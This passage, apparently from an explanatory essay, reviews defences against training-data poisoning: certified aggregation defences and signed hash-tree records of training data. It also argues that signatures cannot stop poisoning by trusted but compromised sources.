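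Other designs, such as the one in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), spread each part of the data over several models. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that these guarantees need only a limit on how many votes one example can affect.

### Signed data records

Signatures protect the data instead of the model. Dahme proposes giving every training example a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the label or the file. The system combines these codes in pairs until a single code represents the whole data set, and the data's owner signs that code. Before training, the program recomputes the code and stops if it differs from the signed one, as it will if even one label out of millions has changed.

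This removes no examples, so it does not lower precision or recall, and it protects rare classes as well as common ones. It also gives the operator a trustworthy earlier version to return to if someone tampers with the data later.

Dahme goes too far in considering measures like these the only reliable defences against his attacks. A signature proves that nobody has changed a record since the owner signed it, not that the record was true. Dahme's own list of possible attackers includes a compromised annotation company, which could sign its false labels. Signatures also wouldn't have stopped the dictionary emails, which were genuine spam with correct labels, or the altered ransomware on VirusTotal, which accepts files from anyone. Signatures would help after such an attack if each record also named its source, since the operator could then remove everything from one contributor and retrain.
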